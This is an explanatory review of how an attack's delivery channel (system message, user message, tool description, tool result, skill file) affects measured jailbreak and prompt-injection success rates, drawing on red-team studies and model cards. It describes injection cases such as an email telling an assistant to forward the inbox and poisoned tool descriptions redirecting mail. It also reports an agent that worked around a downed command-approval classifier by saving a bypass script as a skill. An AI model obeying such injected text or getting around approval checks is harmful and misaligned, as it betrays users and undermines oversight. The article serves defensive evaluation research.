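# How the delivery channel of an attack changes measured jailbreak success

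## How text reaches a model and what an attack success rate measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models to build chatbots and software agents, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text from several sources at once. The company writes some of the text, the user types some, and the rest comes from emails, web pages and files that neither of them wrote. Anyone who can add text to any of these sources can try to make the model misbehave. Security researchers measure these attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that work.

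A channel is where a piece of text reaches a model, which can be the system message, the user's message, a tool's description, a tool's result or a document. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put identical malicious instructions into different channels of ten models and got very different success rates.

### From messages to a single sequence

Suppose the builder of an email assistant writes a system message, which opens the conversation with standing instructions to help the user with their mail and to ask before sending anything outside the company. The builder also gives the assistant a tool, which is a function that another program runs at the model's request, and a tool description, which is a short explanation that this tool fetches the newest messages in the inbox. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email. The model requests the tool, the program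 fetches the mail, and the text that comes back is the tool result. In this case, it is a note from Bob suggesting a meeting at ten, followed by an instruction to forward the entire inbox to an outside address. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) opens with a very similar case, in which the assistant complies.

A person looking at the application sees four separate things, but the model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, a template turns the list of messages into that sequence and often inserts control tokens to mark where each message begins and what its role is. The role can be system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should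 behave, specifies that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it.

A model has to learn what these markers mean, and different models learn different ones. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, one of which marks the start and end of the user's messages while the other labels each speaker. Either would perform far worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Nothing in the sequence itself prevents a model from acting on a sentence under the wrong label. Whether it does depends on its training and on how well it keeps track of who is speaking.

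Text from a tool enters the conversation at two points, as the tool's description and as its result. A model cannot run a tool itself. It writes a request, and the developer's program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation under the tool role, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes. The description arrives earlier, alongside more trusted text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a developer supplies tools to Claude, Anthropic's software builds a single system prompt from the tool definitions followed by the developer's own system message. Harmony, OpenAI's format for its downloadable gpt-oss models, places tool descriptions inside the developer message. In both cases, a description written by a stranger can end up among the most trusted text in the conversation, ahead of anything the user types. Anthropic also advises developers to say in the description when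 the model should and shouldn't use the tool, so even an honest description contains instructions that an agent has to follow to use the tool properly.

The same document can reach a model under different labels and in different positions. It carries the user label if the user pasted it, and the tool label if the assistant opened it with a browser. An application can also load a file as standing instructions, as some coding agents do with their configuration files.

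### Who outranks whom

Wallace and colleagues attributed the success of many attacks to models treating all this text as equally authoritative, which they compared to a computer running every program with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. It placed system messages first, user messages next and tool results last. OpenAI later added the developer role, and both *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) give the updated order as system, developer, user, tool.

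Because of this change, two experiments on "the system message" can be testing different ranks. In the 2024 paper, the application developer writes the system message, while in OpenAI's newer scheme OpenAI writes it and the developer's text ranks one level below.

Guo and colleagues state the rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the top. Then

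$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Instructions at each rank narrow the options left open by the ranks above, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no options. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor. If the developer tells the model not to give the answer away and the student asks for just the answer, the model should offer a first step.

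The rule works in the email case because the system message prohibits sending mail outside the company unasked. No permitted response forwards the inbox, so the sentence in Bob's note has no effect. Without that prohibition, a response that summarised the email and also forwarded the inbox would still do everything the user asked. Read literally, the formula would allow it, because it contradicts no higher-ranked instruction.

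The ranking therefore needs a supplement, and several exist. Wallace and colleagues count an instruction as misaligned with a higher-ranked one even if it is only irrelevant to it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, treat any action outside what the higher-ranked parties authorised as a conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool results, quoted text and attached files no authority unless someone who has authority delegates some to them.

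Users often give such text authority, though. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's own instruction file, and OpenAI wants the model to do so. OpenAI also wants the model to judge how far to trust each source. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If a user asks for a summary of a pasted article, and its postscript contains instructions to search the user's email for identity numbers and send them off, the model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the rest, even though all of the text was labelled as user input. If a user tells the assistant to follow a page on the company wiki, and the instructions there include removing two-factor login, the model should stop and check.

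Kariyappa and Suh argue that no message is inherently an instruction or data. Their example is an email asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is data to summarize. If the user asks the assistant to answer new mail, the same email becomes a request to act on, and it conflicts with a system message that bans sharing project details with outsiders. A label therefore gives the model a default, but the right response to a sentence can still change with the task.

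### Attacks on rules and attacks on rank

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do something its safety rules forbid no matter who asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and gives a request for help making a bomb as an example. Under the Model Spec, even a system message announcing a special testing mode does not lift the most basic of these rules. The ideal attack success rate for a jailbreak is therefore close to zero in every channel, and a channel with a higher rate is a weak spot.

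Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys an instruction from text that has no authority to give one. The injection is direct if the user types it, as when a customer tells a car dealer's sales bot to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. It is indirect if outside content carries it, as Bob's note does. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that indirect delivery makes the user the target, and that one poisoned page can compromise every system that reads it.

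Often the only thing wrong with an injected instruction is its source. If the owner of an inbox asks an assistant to forward every email to another address, the assistant should normally do it. It should not do it if the same request appears in an email from someone else. The ideal compliance rate for this request is therefore near 100% in the user's message and near zero in a tool result. The channel gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the ASRs of two channels carrying the same text, should then be close to 100 points. A tester who reports the user-message figure as "attack success" is partly counting ordinary instruction following. A rate of zero in both channels would also be a failure. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could resist prompt injections by never following lower-ranked text, but that this would greatly reduce its ability to follow instructions.

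The two kinds of attack overlap. Wallace and colleagues observe that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, because they target safety behaviour that the model learned in training. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, so the same forbidden request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. A web page that tells an agent to write malware is an attempt at both kinds of attack. Still, a gap in success rates between channels is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing whether the test used requests that the model should refuse from anyone or only from an untrusted source.

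### What goes into the rate

Syed and Yasaei write the ASR on a channel $x$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_x = \frac{s_x}{n_x},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of scored attempts and $s_x$ the number of successes among them. The formula leaves three choices to the tester: what counts as success, what goes into the denominator, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

With an agent, the tester can check mechanically whether the model called a tool with the attacker's inputs. With a written reply, a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model has to judge, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the mistakes do. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate to expect is

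$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

They take two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Their argument is about comparing systems and attack methods, but it also applies to channels. A judge that makes different errors on chat replies than on tool calls can produce a measured gap between channels where none exists.

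An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which runs are counted. Syed and Yasaei leave out ambiguous runs and runs that ended in an error. If a channel has 30 successes, 50 failures and 20 ambiguous runs, its ASR is 37.5% by their method and 30% if the ambiguous runs are included. A channel that produces more ambiguous output can therefore look more or less dangerous for that reason alone. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because published rates usually count goals, meaning harmful requests, rather than attacks. In many studies, a goal counts as met if any one of dozens of attacks on it works.

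That makes the number of attempts decisive. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 attempts. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method, which had 392 responses per request to pick from, and 31% for a rival method, which had one. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, with no attack attached. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random. By their judge, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for a single try, with a slightly different judge.

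### Moving one text between channels

To isolate the effect of the channel, a tester needs a matched-payload comparison, in which the payload (the adversarial text) stays the same and only the channel changes. If testers write one attack for tool descriptions and a different one for tool results, a difference in ASR may come from the text rather than the channel. The user's task, the available tools and the scoring also have to stay the same.

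Syed and Yasaei keep the malicious action and its pretext byte-identical, and they also hold the user's task and the randomness settings fixed. Their software checks this for every pair of cases it generates. Differences in tools and scoring are easier to overlook. A model with tools can carry out actions that a model without them can only describe, and this difference in affordance (what the model is able to do in the test) also changes the ASR.

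Syed and Yasaei's results for Qwen3 Next 80B show how much the choice of baseline matters. With the payload in the user's message and no tools, the attack succeeded in 16.0% of cases, as judged from the model's replies. With the payload still in the user's message, but with tools available and a mechanical check for the harmful tool call, it succeeded in 83.7%. With the payload on the tool side, the rate was 41.5%. The tool side therefore looks 25.5 points more dangerous than the user's message against the first baseline, but 42.2 points less dangerous against the second. Syed and Yasaei rightly make the second comparison their main one, because the first changes the tools and the scoring along with the channel.

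A narrower design avoids the problem by staying inside a single tool. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the attacker controls one tool and puts the payload at the end of either its description or its return value. The task, tools, success test and surrounding software stay the same.

The channel affects when a model reads an attack. A model reads a tool's description before it chooses a tool, but reads the tool's result only after calling it. If the payload is in the result and the model never calls the tool, the payload never reaches the model, and the tester has to decide whether to count the run as a failed attack or as no attack.

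## System messages and instruction files compared with user messages

In May 2025 the security company NCC Group published *Where You Inject Matters* (Estévez, 2025), a small comparison of the same payload in three message roles. A script gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, some background text and a user's question to answer from it. The background text contained an instruction to summarise the conversation, encode the summary and print it as part of a web address. Whoever controls that address receives the summary if anything later opens it. Estévez ran the script 100 times each with the background text in a system message, an assistant message and a user message. A run counted as a success if the model printed an address containing information from the conversation.

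The attack succeeded in 86% of runs in the system role, 92% in the assistant role and 52% in the user role. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

and a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives an approximate 95% interval. The gap between the system and user roles is therefore 34 points, give or take 12. The gap between the assistant and system roles is 6 points, give or take 9, which is within chance. These margins cover only the luck of repeated runs. A test of one payload on one old model can't show how the gap changes with another payload or a newer model.

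Estévez attributes the result to instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to give system messages more weight than user messages. This fits the system role's lead over the user role but does not explain the assistant role's 92%, because OpenAI's ranking does not include the assistant's earlier replies. Perhaps the model tends to continue whatever it appears to have already written, but the experiment did not test this.

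The labels in the experiment attributed the background text and its instruction to the developer, the model itself or the user, never to an outsider. Both the developer and the user are entitled to give instructions, so the test measures what happens when an application puts untrusted text under a trusted label. According to Estévez, applications frequently do this by adding retrieved context as assistant or even system messages. Estévez recommends confining such text to the user role and suggests that AI companies train their models on a separate role for data. On gpt-4o-mini, the attack would still have worked about half the time with the text in the user role.

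### Jailbreaks in the system message

Few newer tests make the same comparison. The longest series comes from xAI, which develops the Grok models, and uses requests that a model should refuse from anyone. For the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI collected requests for help with serious crimes and put jailbreak text in either the user message or the system message. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also report results separately for these two placements. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

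| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The gap is at most a couple of points, and it changes direction between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. However, rates this close to zero leave little room for a gap. xAI used single-turn jailbreak templates for the two later models, and a stronger attack might show a larger difference between the roles. The cards also don't establish that the jailbreak text was the same in both roles. Comparisons between rows are weaker still, because xAI found while testing Grok 4.1 that an error had limited its earlier tests to English prompts. Jailbreaks appear to make Grok 4.1 safer, probably because xAI scored the jailbreak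 tests by looking for answers to requests that the model would previously have refused.

The same card for Grok 4.20 also reports an automated audit in which another program built detailed scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse at a rate of 0.18 in the agentic scenarios, and 0.32 when the audit also overrode the system prompt. With the same override, Grok 4's rate stayed at 0.16 and Grok 4.1's fell from 0.24 to 0.20. xAI describes the new weakness as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. Grok 4.20's ASR of zero for "system jailbreak", rounded to the nearest percentage point, therefore shows that it resisted stock jailbreaks in the system message, but does not cover system prompts that encourage misuse over a longer task, which made it easier to misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* no longer divides jailbreak rates by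 role, which ends the series.

A system message can also contain defences against attacks. xAI found that putting its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in Grok 4's system prompt greatly reduced the success of attacks. An attacker who replaces the system message removes that protection as well as adding the payload. Unless the tester keeps the protective text in both conditions, the measured difference between system-message and user-message attacks includes the effect of removing it.

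OpenAI's newer developer role has received less attention. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, found that developer messages written to support a jailbreak markedly raised its success on several OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Because their attacks use the developer and user messages together, the result shows that controlling a second, higher-ranked channel helps an attacker, but not how much the success rate changes when the same text is moved from one channel to the other.

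### A tampered instruction file

An attacker doesn't need direct access to a system message if an agent builds that message from a file. *Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, 2026) tested this with a question-answering agent that built its system message from a text file supplied by the user. The agent was written with LangChain, a widely used software library. In the control condition, the file told the model only to be a helpful assistant. In the main attack condition, it contained a jailbreak that combined several personas with text from an automated jailbreak generator.

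Both conditions used the same 270 user questions, 30 in each of nine categories, including malware, hate speech and physical harm. Across seven open-weight models, 9 of 1,890 attempts (0.5%) succeeded in the control condition, compared with 846 (44.8%) with the tampered file. The success rate with the tampered file was lowest for GLM-5.3-flash, at 13.7%, and highest for Gemma 4 26B, at 68.9%. It was 31.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% for Mistral Small. Disguising the user's question didn't improve the attack on average. The mean success rate was 43.4% when invisible characters replaced the spaces in the question, and 30.1% when the question used phonetic spelling.

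This is strong evidence that a corrupted system message can undo refusals in these models. However, the experiment did not measure the channel gap, because it did not test the same jailbreak in the user's message. If the jailbreak had also succeeded 45% of the time there, the gap would be zero, and the file would matter only because it gave an outsider a way to deliver the attack. If the user-message rate had been 10%, the system role would have added about 35 points. Manjusha and Emani acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the persona in the file from that of the underlying attack.

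The scoring also leaves some doubt about the control. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, classified every reply, and the researchers have not yet checked its classifications against human judgements. Two of the nine categories were legal opinions and health consultations. Zhang and colleagues examined categories with the same names in another dataset, SafeBench, and found that GPT-4o flagged none of the legal questions and only 2% of the health questions as harmful, compared with an average of 92% in the plainly harmful categories. Some of the control's failed attacks could therefore be normal answers that the classifier marked as harmless, rather than refusals. This could hardly account for a rise of 44 points, but it makes the control a weaker test of how often the models refuse.

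### Changing the system message around a fixed attack

The control's one-line system message raises another problem, because even a harmless system message can change how well a jailbreak works. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this by leaving the attack in the user's message and changing the system message above it. The researchers used an automated tool to generate 300 successful jailbreak prompts for each of seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, under each of three settings: a short system message, a long one and none. They then tried each set of prompts on the same model under the other two settings.

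Of the prompts developed without a system message, 31.0% succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat under the short message and 7.0% under the long one. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the figures were 91.7% and 32.7%. The paper's example contrasts the 7% with 100% under no system message, but that rate is 100% by construction because the researchers generated the prompts to succeed in that setting. The comparison between the short and long messages is fairer.

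The long system message gave the lowest overall jailbreak success rate on all seven models, though it made almost no difference on Vicuna 13B, a model derived from Llama 2. A short message sometimes did worse than none. Of the prompts developed under the long message, 97.0% succeeded on Llama 2 13B Chat with the short message and 67.7% with no system message. Rewording a message while keeping its meaning and approximate length also changed the rate on every model except the two Vicuna versions.

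These models are old, but the effect persists. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role prompts shared online, such as instructions to act as a translator or a maths teacher. A prompt for a philosophy tutor raised jailbreak success by 50 points, and one for a performance engineer, whose job is to speed up code, lowered it by 10. Neither prompt contained an attack. Some of the 44-point rise in *Poisoned Skills* might therefore come from giving the model any elaborate role to play, so a better control would be a harmless persona file about as long as the tampered one.

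The same problem affects matched comparisons between the system and user roles. Moving a payload from the user message to the system message also changes the system message that applies to the user's request. A tester can reduce this difference by keeping the original system message and adding the payload after it, as a separate message if the software allows. This comes closer to changing only the role label, although the payload's position still changes.

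### Who can write there

The operator of a consumer website normally controls the system message. xAI left system-message jailbreaks out of its tests of Grok 4's web version because users there cannot supply a custom system message. Developers who reach a model through its API, the interface for other companies' software, usually can supply one. When a developer writes a harmful system message, the attacker is the model provider's customer, and the victim may be a third party or the developer's own user.

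Outsiders can insert text into an application's instructions through the material it assembles them from, such as skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can use for a particular kind of work, such as making presentations. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reports that third-party developers write most skills and publish them in online marketplaces, and that users rarely inspect them closely. The agent's software puts the skill's name, location and short description in the system prompt, but the agent opens the full instructions only when it decides it needs them.

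One skill can therefore reach the model through two channels. Its description arrives in the system message, and if the agent uses a tool to read the rest of the file, the body arrives as a tool result. *Poisoned Skills* put the whole file in the system prompt, so its rates apply more directly to instruction files an agent loads at the start than to skills it opens on demand. Schmotz and colleagues mostly let the attacker control only the body, but in a stronger variant the attacker also changes the description.

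*Skill-Inject* contains 202 test cases, each pairing an injected instruction with a legitimate task. Of the injected instructions, 30 are blatantly harmful and 41 are harmful only in some contexts. The attacks include stealing data and locking the user's files. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a later paper on detecting such attacks, summarises the success rates in *Skill-Inject* as 7–17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 57–83% for Google's Gemini models. Schmotz and colleagues also tested each of the most blatant instructions five times, varying the skill, the user's task and the line where the instruction appeared. For most models, more than half of those instructions succeeded at least once.

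Real attackers seem to prefer package impersonation to prompt injection for now. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected in the wild, 86.3% relied on impersonating software packages that other programs depend on, and almost none used prompt injection. Prompt injection may be rare, or the people who find malicious skills may be missing it. *SkillSecurer* describes a benchmark in which conventional scanners caught only 21–35% of prompt-injection and related attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%.

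An agent can sometimes write to this channel itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an incident during internal use, when a classifier that approves the agent's commands was down. A near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, so that it could work around future outages, and saved the workaround as a new skill. No attacker was involved, but an agent that can save skills could presumably save an injected instruction the same way, and a later session would then read it as part of its own guidance.

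An attack on the system message also lasts longer than one in a user's message. One change to a shared system prompt can affect thousands of conversations, whereas an attacker who types into the user's message has to start again each time. A success rate per conversation does not measure this persistence. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) studied attackers who corrupt a system prompt so that the model gives wrong answers to ordinary users. The bluntest method affected most questions, while faulty worked examples affected only questions related to them. On arithmetic problems, asking the model to reason step by step did not protect the user. The user had to write out the correct steps in detail, which leaves little reason to ask the model. On a task of finding security flaws in code, the model was still heavily affected even when given hints about the possible kinds of flaw.

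### When obedience is the correct result

Developers write system messages for models to obey, so a high success rate through that channel can be a sign that the model works. *Skill-Inject* shows that a small change in context can separate correct behavior from a security failure. In one of its tests, a presentation skill includes an instruction to upload a copy of every edited file to an outside server. The researchers ran such cases with a system prompt policy that approved the action, one that prohibited it, and no policy. Uploading the file is correct under the first policy and a security failure under the second. Schmotz and colleagues consider the case with no policy ambiguous, since an agent that refused every such instruction would also refuse a lot of legitimate work.

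They argue that an instruction hierarchy is less useful for skills than for emails or web pages, because a skill consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Manjusha and Emani recommend a hierarchy that puts fixed developer policies above the content of skills, but they haven't tested it. The two positions fit different payloads. A jailbreak in a skill file conflicts with higher-ranking safety rules, so a model that applied the ranking would ignore it. The instruction to upload a backup, like the one in Bob's note, doesn't break any rule unless somebody has written one against it, so the developer has to decide in advance what skills may do.

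A ranking also offers no protection once the attacker controls the highest-ranked text. If someone alters the file that becomes the system prompt, the model receives the attacker's text labelled as the operator's. The model can still refuse harmful requests, because no operator can authorise them, but it may have no way to tell that the operator didn't write an instruction to send data to a new address. In that case, protection has to come from outside the model. Manjusha and Emani suggest that operators sign their instruction files and review what has changed after each update.

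Some developers now report obedience to harmful operators separately from obedience to harmful users. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, which ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic scored "harmful system prompt compliance" and "cooperation with human misuse" as different behaviours. The difference between the two scores does not measure the effect of the channel, because Anthropic did not test the same requests in both roles. Anthropic also averages each score over all scenarios, including many where the behaviour had little chance of occurring, and advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

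## One instruction in a user message, a tool description and a tool result

An agent reads much of its outside text through tools. Syed and Yasaei used 98 attacks in three families to test what happens when an instruction arrives through a tool instead of the user's message.

Fifty of the attacks are tool poisoning, in which one tool's description contains an instruction to misuse another tool. The description might say that all outgoing email must go to a different address for security reasons. When the user later asks the agent to email a colleague, the agent calls its ordinary email tool with the attacker's address, and the poisoned tool never runs. Another 24 attacks are indirect prompt injections in the results of tools with honest descriptions. Some imitate a system notice, some pose as a postscript or an editor's note, and some have no obvious markers. Syed and Yasaei call the remaining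 24 attacks cross-tool shadowing. In these, the agent has two harmless-looking tools, and the description of one adds a step to the use of the other, such as sending a copy of every saved file to an outside server.

They ran each attack three times on ten open-weight models, the largest being DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters). They put the payload in the user's message (with and without tools), on the tool side (in a description or a result, depending on the attack family), and in the system message. For tool poisoning, they also showed the poisoned description as catalogue text for a tool the model couldn't call, to separate the effect of reading the description from that of having the tool. In the last condition, the models had the tools and the user's task but no payload. The success rate was zero, so the models weren't making the attacker's tool calls by accident.

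### The Safety Asymmetry Score

Syed and Yasaei summarise each model's results in a Safety Asymmetry Score (SAS), which is the ASR on the tool side minus the ASR in the user's message:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{chat}}.$$

A positive score means that the attacks work better through a tool. The chat condition in this formula has no tools, and another model judges its replies, so the score mixes the effect of the channel with those of the tools and the scoring. The controlled version of the score gives the model the same tools on both sides and applies the same tool-call check:

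$$\mathrm{SAS}_{\text{trust}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{chat}+T}.$$

The table shows both scores in percentage points. Syed and Yasaei call a model "agent-native" if its developer's documentation presents tool or agent use as a main goal of its later training, and "general" otherwise.

| Model | Group | User message, no tools | User message, with tools | Tool side | SAS | Controlled SAS |
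|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | agent-native | 12.2% | 36.7% | 47.3% | +35.0 | +10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | agent-native | 16.4% | 35.4% | 37.1% | +20.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | agent-native | 21.8% | 45.6% | 43.9% | +22.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | general | 62.2% | 85.7% | 59.2% | −3.1 | −26.5 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | agent-native | 55.3% | 61.2% | 34.7% | −20.6 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 35.0% | 75.9% | 45.6% | +10.5 | −30.3 |
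| Qwen2.5 72B | general | 55.9% | 74.6% | 39.3% | −16.6 | −35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 55.1% | 79.3% | 40.1% | −15.0 | −39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | agent-native | 16.0% | 83.7% | 41.5% | +25.5 | −42.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 62.2% | 73.1% | 25.2% | −37.1 | −48.0 |

Attacks in the user's message succeeded more often with tools on all ten models, by 26 points on average. The rise was largest for Qwen3 Next 80B, whose score fell from +25.5 to −42.2 with the control. The scores for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 20B also turned negative, leaving only two models with a positive score.

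The change of scoring explains little of this difference. One of the researchers labelled a sample of chat replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 6 of the 26 successful attacks in the sample, so it catches about 77% of successes, and it marked no failed attacks as successful. A measured 16.0% for Qwen3 Next would correspond to a true rate of about 21% by the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, still far below 83.7%.

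A negative score is usually good. In the user-message version of the email attack, the user asks the model to send the message to the other address, which a stranger's tool description has no authority to request. An ideal model would therefore score close to −100, while a score near zero means that the model obeys a tool description about as much as it obeys the user.

However, the controlled score doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Qwen3 235B scores −26.5 but followed the tool-side instruction in 59.2% of runs, the highest rate of any model tested. GLM 4.6 has a worse-looking score of +1.7 but followed the tool-side instruction in only 37.1% of runs. The tool-side rate is therefore the first figure to check when choosing a model for an agent.

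Syed and Yasaei's 95% intervals extend about 7 points either side of each controlled score, as they would for 294 independent attempts. But every model faced 98 attacks three times each, at a setting that makes its replies nearly the same each time. If the repeats mostly agree, the intervals could be almost twice as wide, and chance alone could explain the +10.5 for GPT-OSS 120B.

### What tools change by themselves

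Other researchers have found that tools make models more compliant even with requests they should refuse from anyone. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with tools for carrying it out. They kept the request the same and changed the setting around it in steps.

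In ordinary chat, the models refused 92% of the requests on average. A system prompt encouraging them to act as agents, with no tools, made little difference (94%). Refusals fell to 69% when the models could see the tools, even though the researchers told them to reply in conversation, and to 53% when the researchers told them to carry out the task. Every model refused less at each of the last two steps, but the size of the drop varied widely. Between ordinary chat and the final setting, Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 78% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 94% to 10%.

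Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge that read the replies when there were no tools, and software that looked for harmful tool calls when there were. This change in scoring could explain some of the drop from 94% to 69%, but not the drop from 69% to 53%, because they scored both of those settings the same way.

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports a similar effect from wording. The paper uses 1,040 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request in ordinary language and the same request written as a series of tool operations. In settings that primed the model to act as an agent, the tool version cut refusals from 85.2% to 45.0% on GPT-OSS 20B and from 80.7% to 69.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

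Tools do not help every attack, though. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three well-known multi-turn jailbreak methods with and without tools for the target. Crescendo escalates gradually from innocent questions, ActorAttack builds the conversation around a cast of characters, and X-Teaming plans its approach and revises its prompts after each failure. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, directed the attacks and could delete failed attempts from the conversation. The goals were 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection.

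| Method | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Behaviours gained | Behaviours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The falls for Crescendo and X-Teaming are too large to be chance, but ActorAttack's rise could easily be luck. Its results changed on 74 of the 200 behaviours, with 42 new successes and 32 new failures. Some of these would have changed in any rerun, because the attacking model writes different messages each time. Dou and Yang think tool calls interrupt the long build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, while tools can make ActorAttack's invented scenario seem more concrete. They didn't test this explanation directly.

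Their target was Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose refusals fell the most in the test by Rodríguez and colleagues. With tools, it complied much more often with plain harmful requests, but somewhat less often when an attacker tried to persuade it over several turns. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it means that nobody can correct a chat-only jailbreak rate for tools by adding a fixed number of points.

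### Agent-native and general models

Syed and Yasaei's main claim is that agent-native models discount instructions that arrive through a tool much less than general models do. The controlled score averages −11.6 points for the agent-native group and −35.8 for the general group, a gap of 24.2 points.

The gap in scores comes from attacks in the user's message, which succeeded in 52.5% of runs on agent-native models and 77.7% on general models with the same tools. An attacker who controlled a tool would have had about the same chance of success against either group, at 40.9% for agent-native models and 41.9% for general ones. These rates don't suggest that training a model to use tools makes it too trusting of tool text. Agent-native models may instead be warier of odd requests from users.

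The groups differ most on tool poisoning, by 37.0 points. In that attack, agent-native models did obey the tool side somewhat more often (53.3% against 46.0%). The difference between the groups is 14.6 points for cross-tool shadowing and 7.3 for injections in tool results.

Syed and Yasaei fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression to check that the gap didn't come from a few easy attacks or one unusual model. The regression gives every model and every attack its own baseline and estimates whether the effect of the channel differs between the groups. The 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, and the result holds after allowing for model size.

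I would still hesitate to extend it to other models.

 

The agent-native scores run from +10.5 to −42.2, a range that includes four of the five general models. The three highest scores all belong to OpenAI and Z.ai models. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +51 points. Moving Qwen3 235B, the one model that was hard to classify, into the agent-native group leaves the gap at 24.0 points. Moving GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 Next into the general group widens it to 38.9 points, but this isn't independent support because Syed and Yasaei picked those two models for their low scores.

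### Descriptions compared with results

Syed and Yasaei also conclude from attack success rates that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool results as data. On agent-native models, attacks in descriptions succeeded in 53.3% of runs, compared with 6.7% for attacks in results. On general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. All ten models except Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

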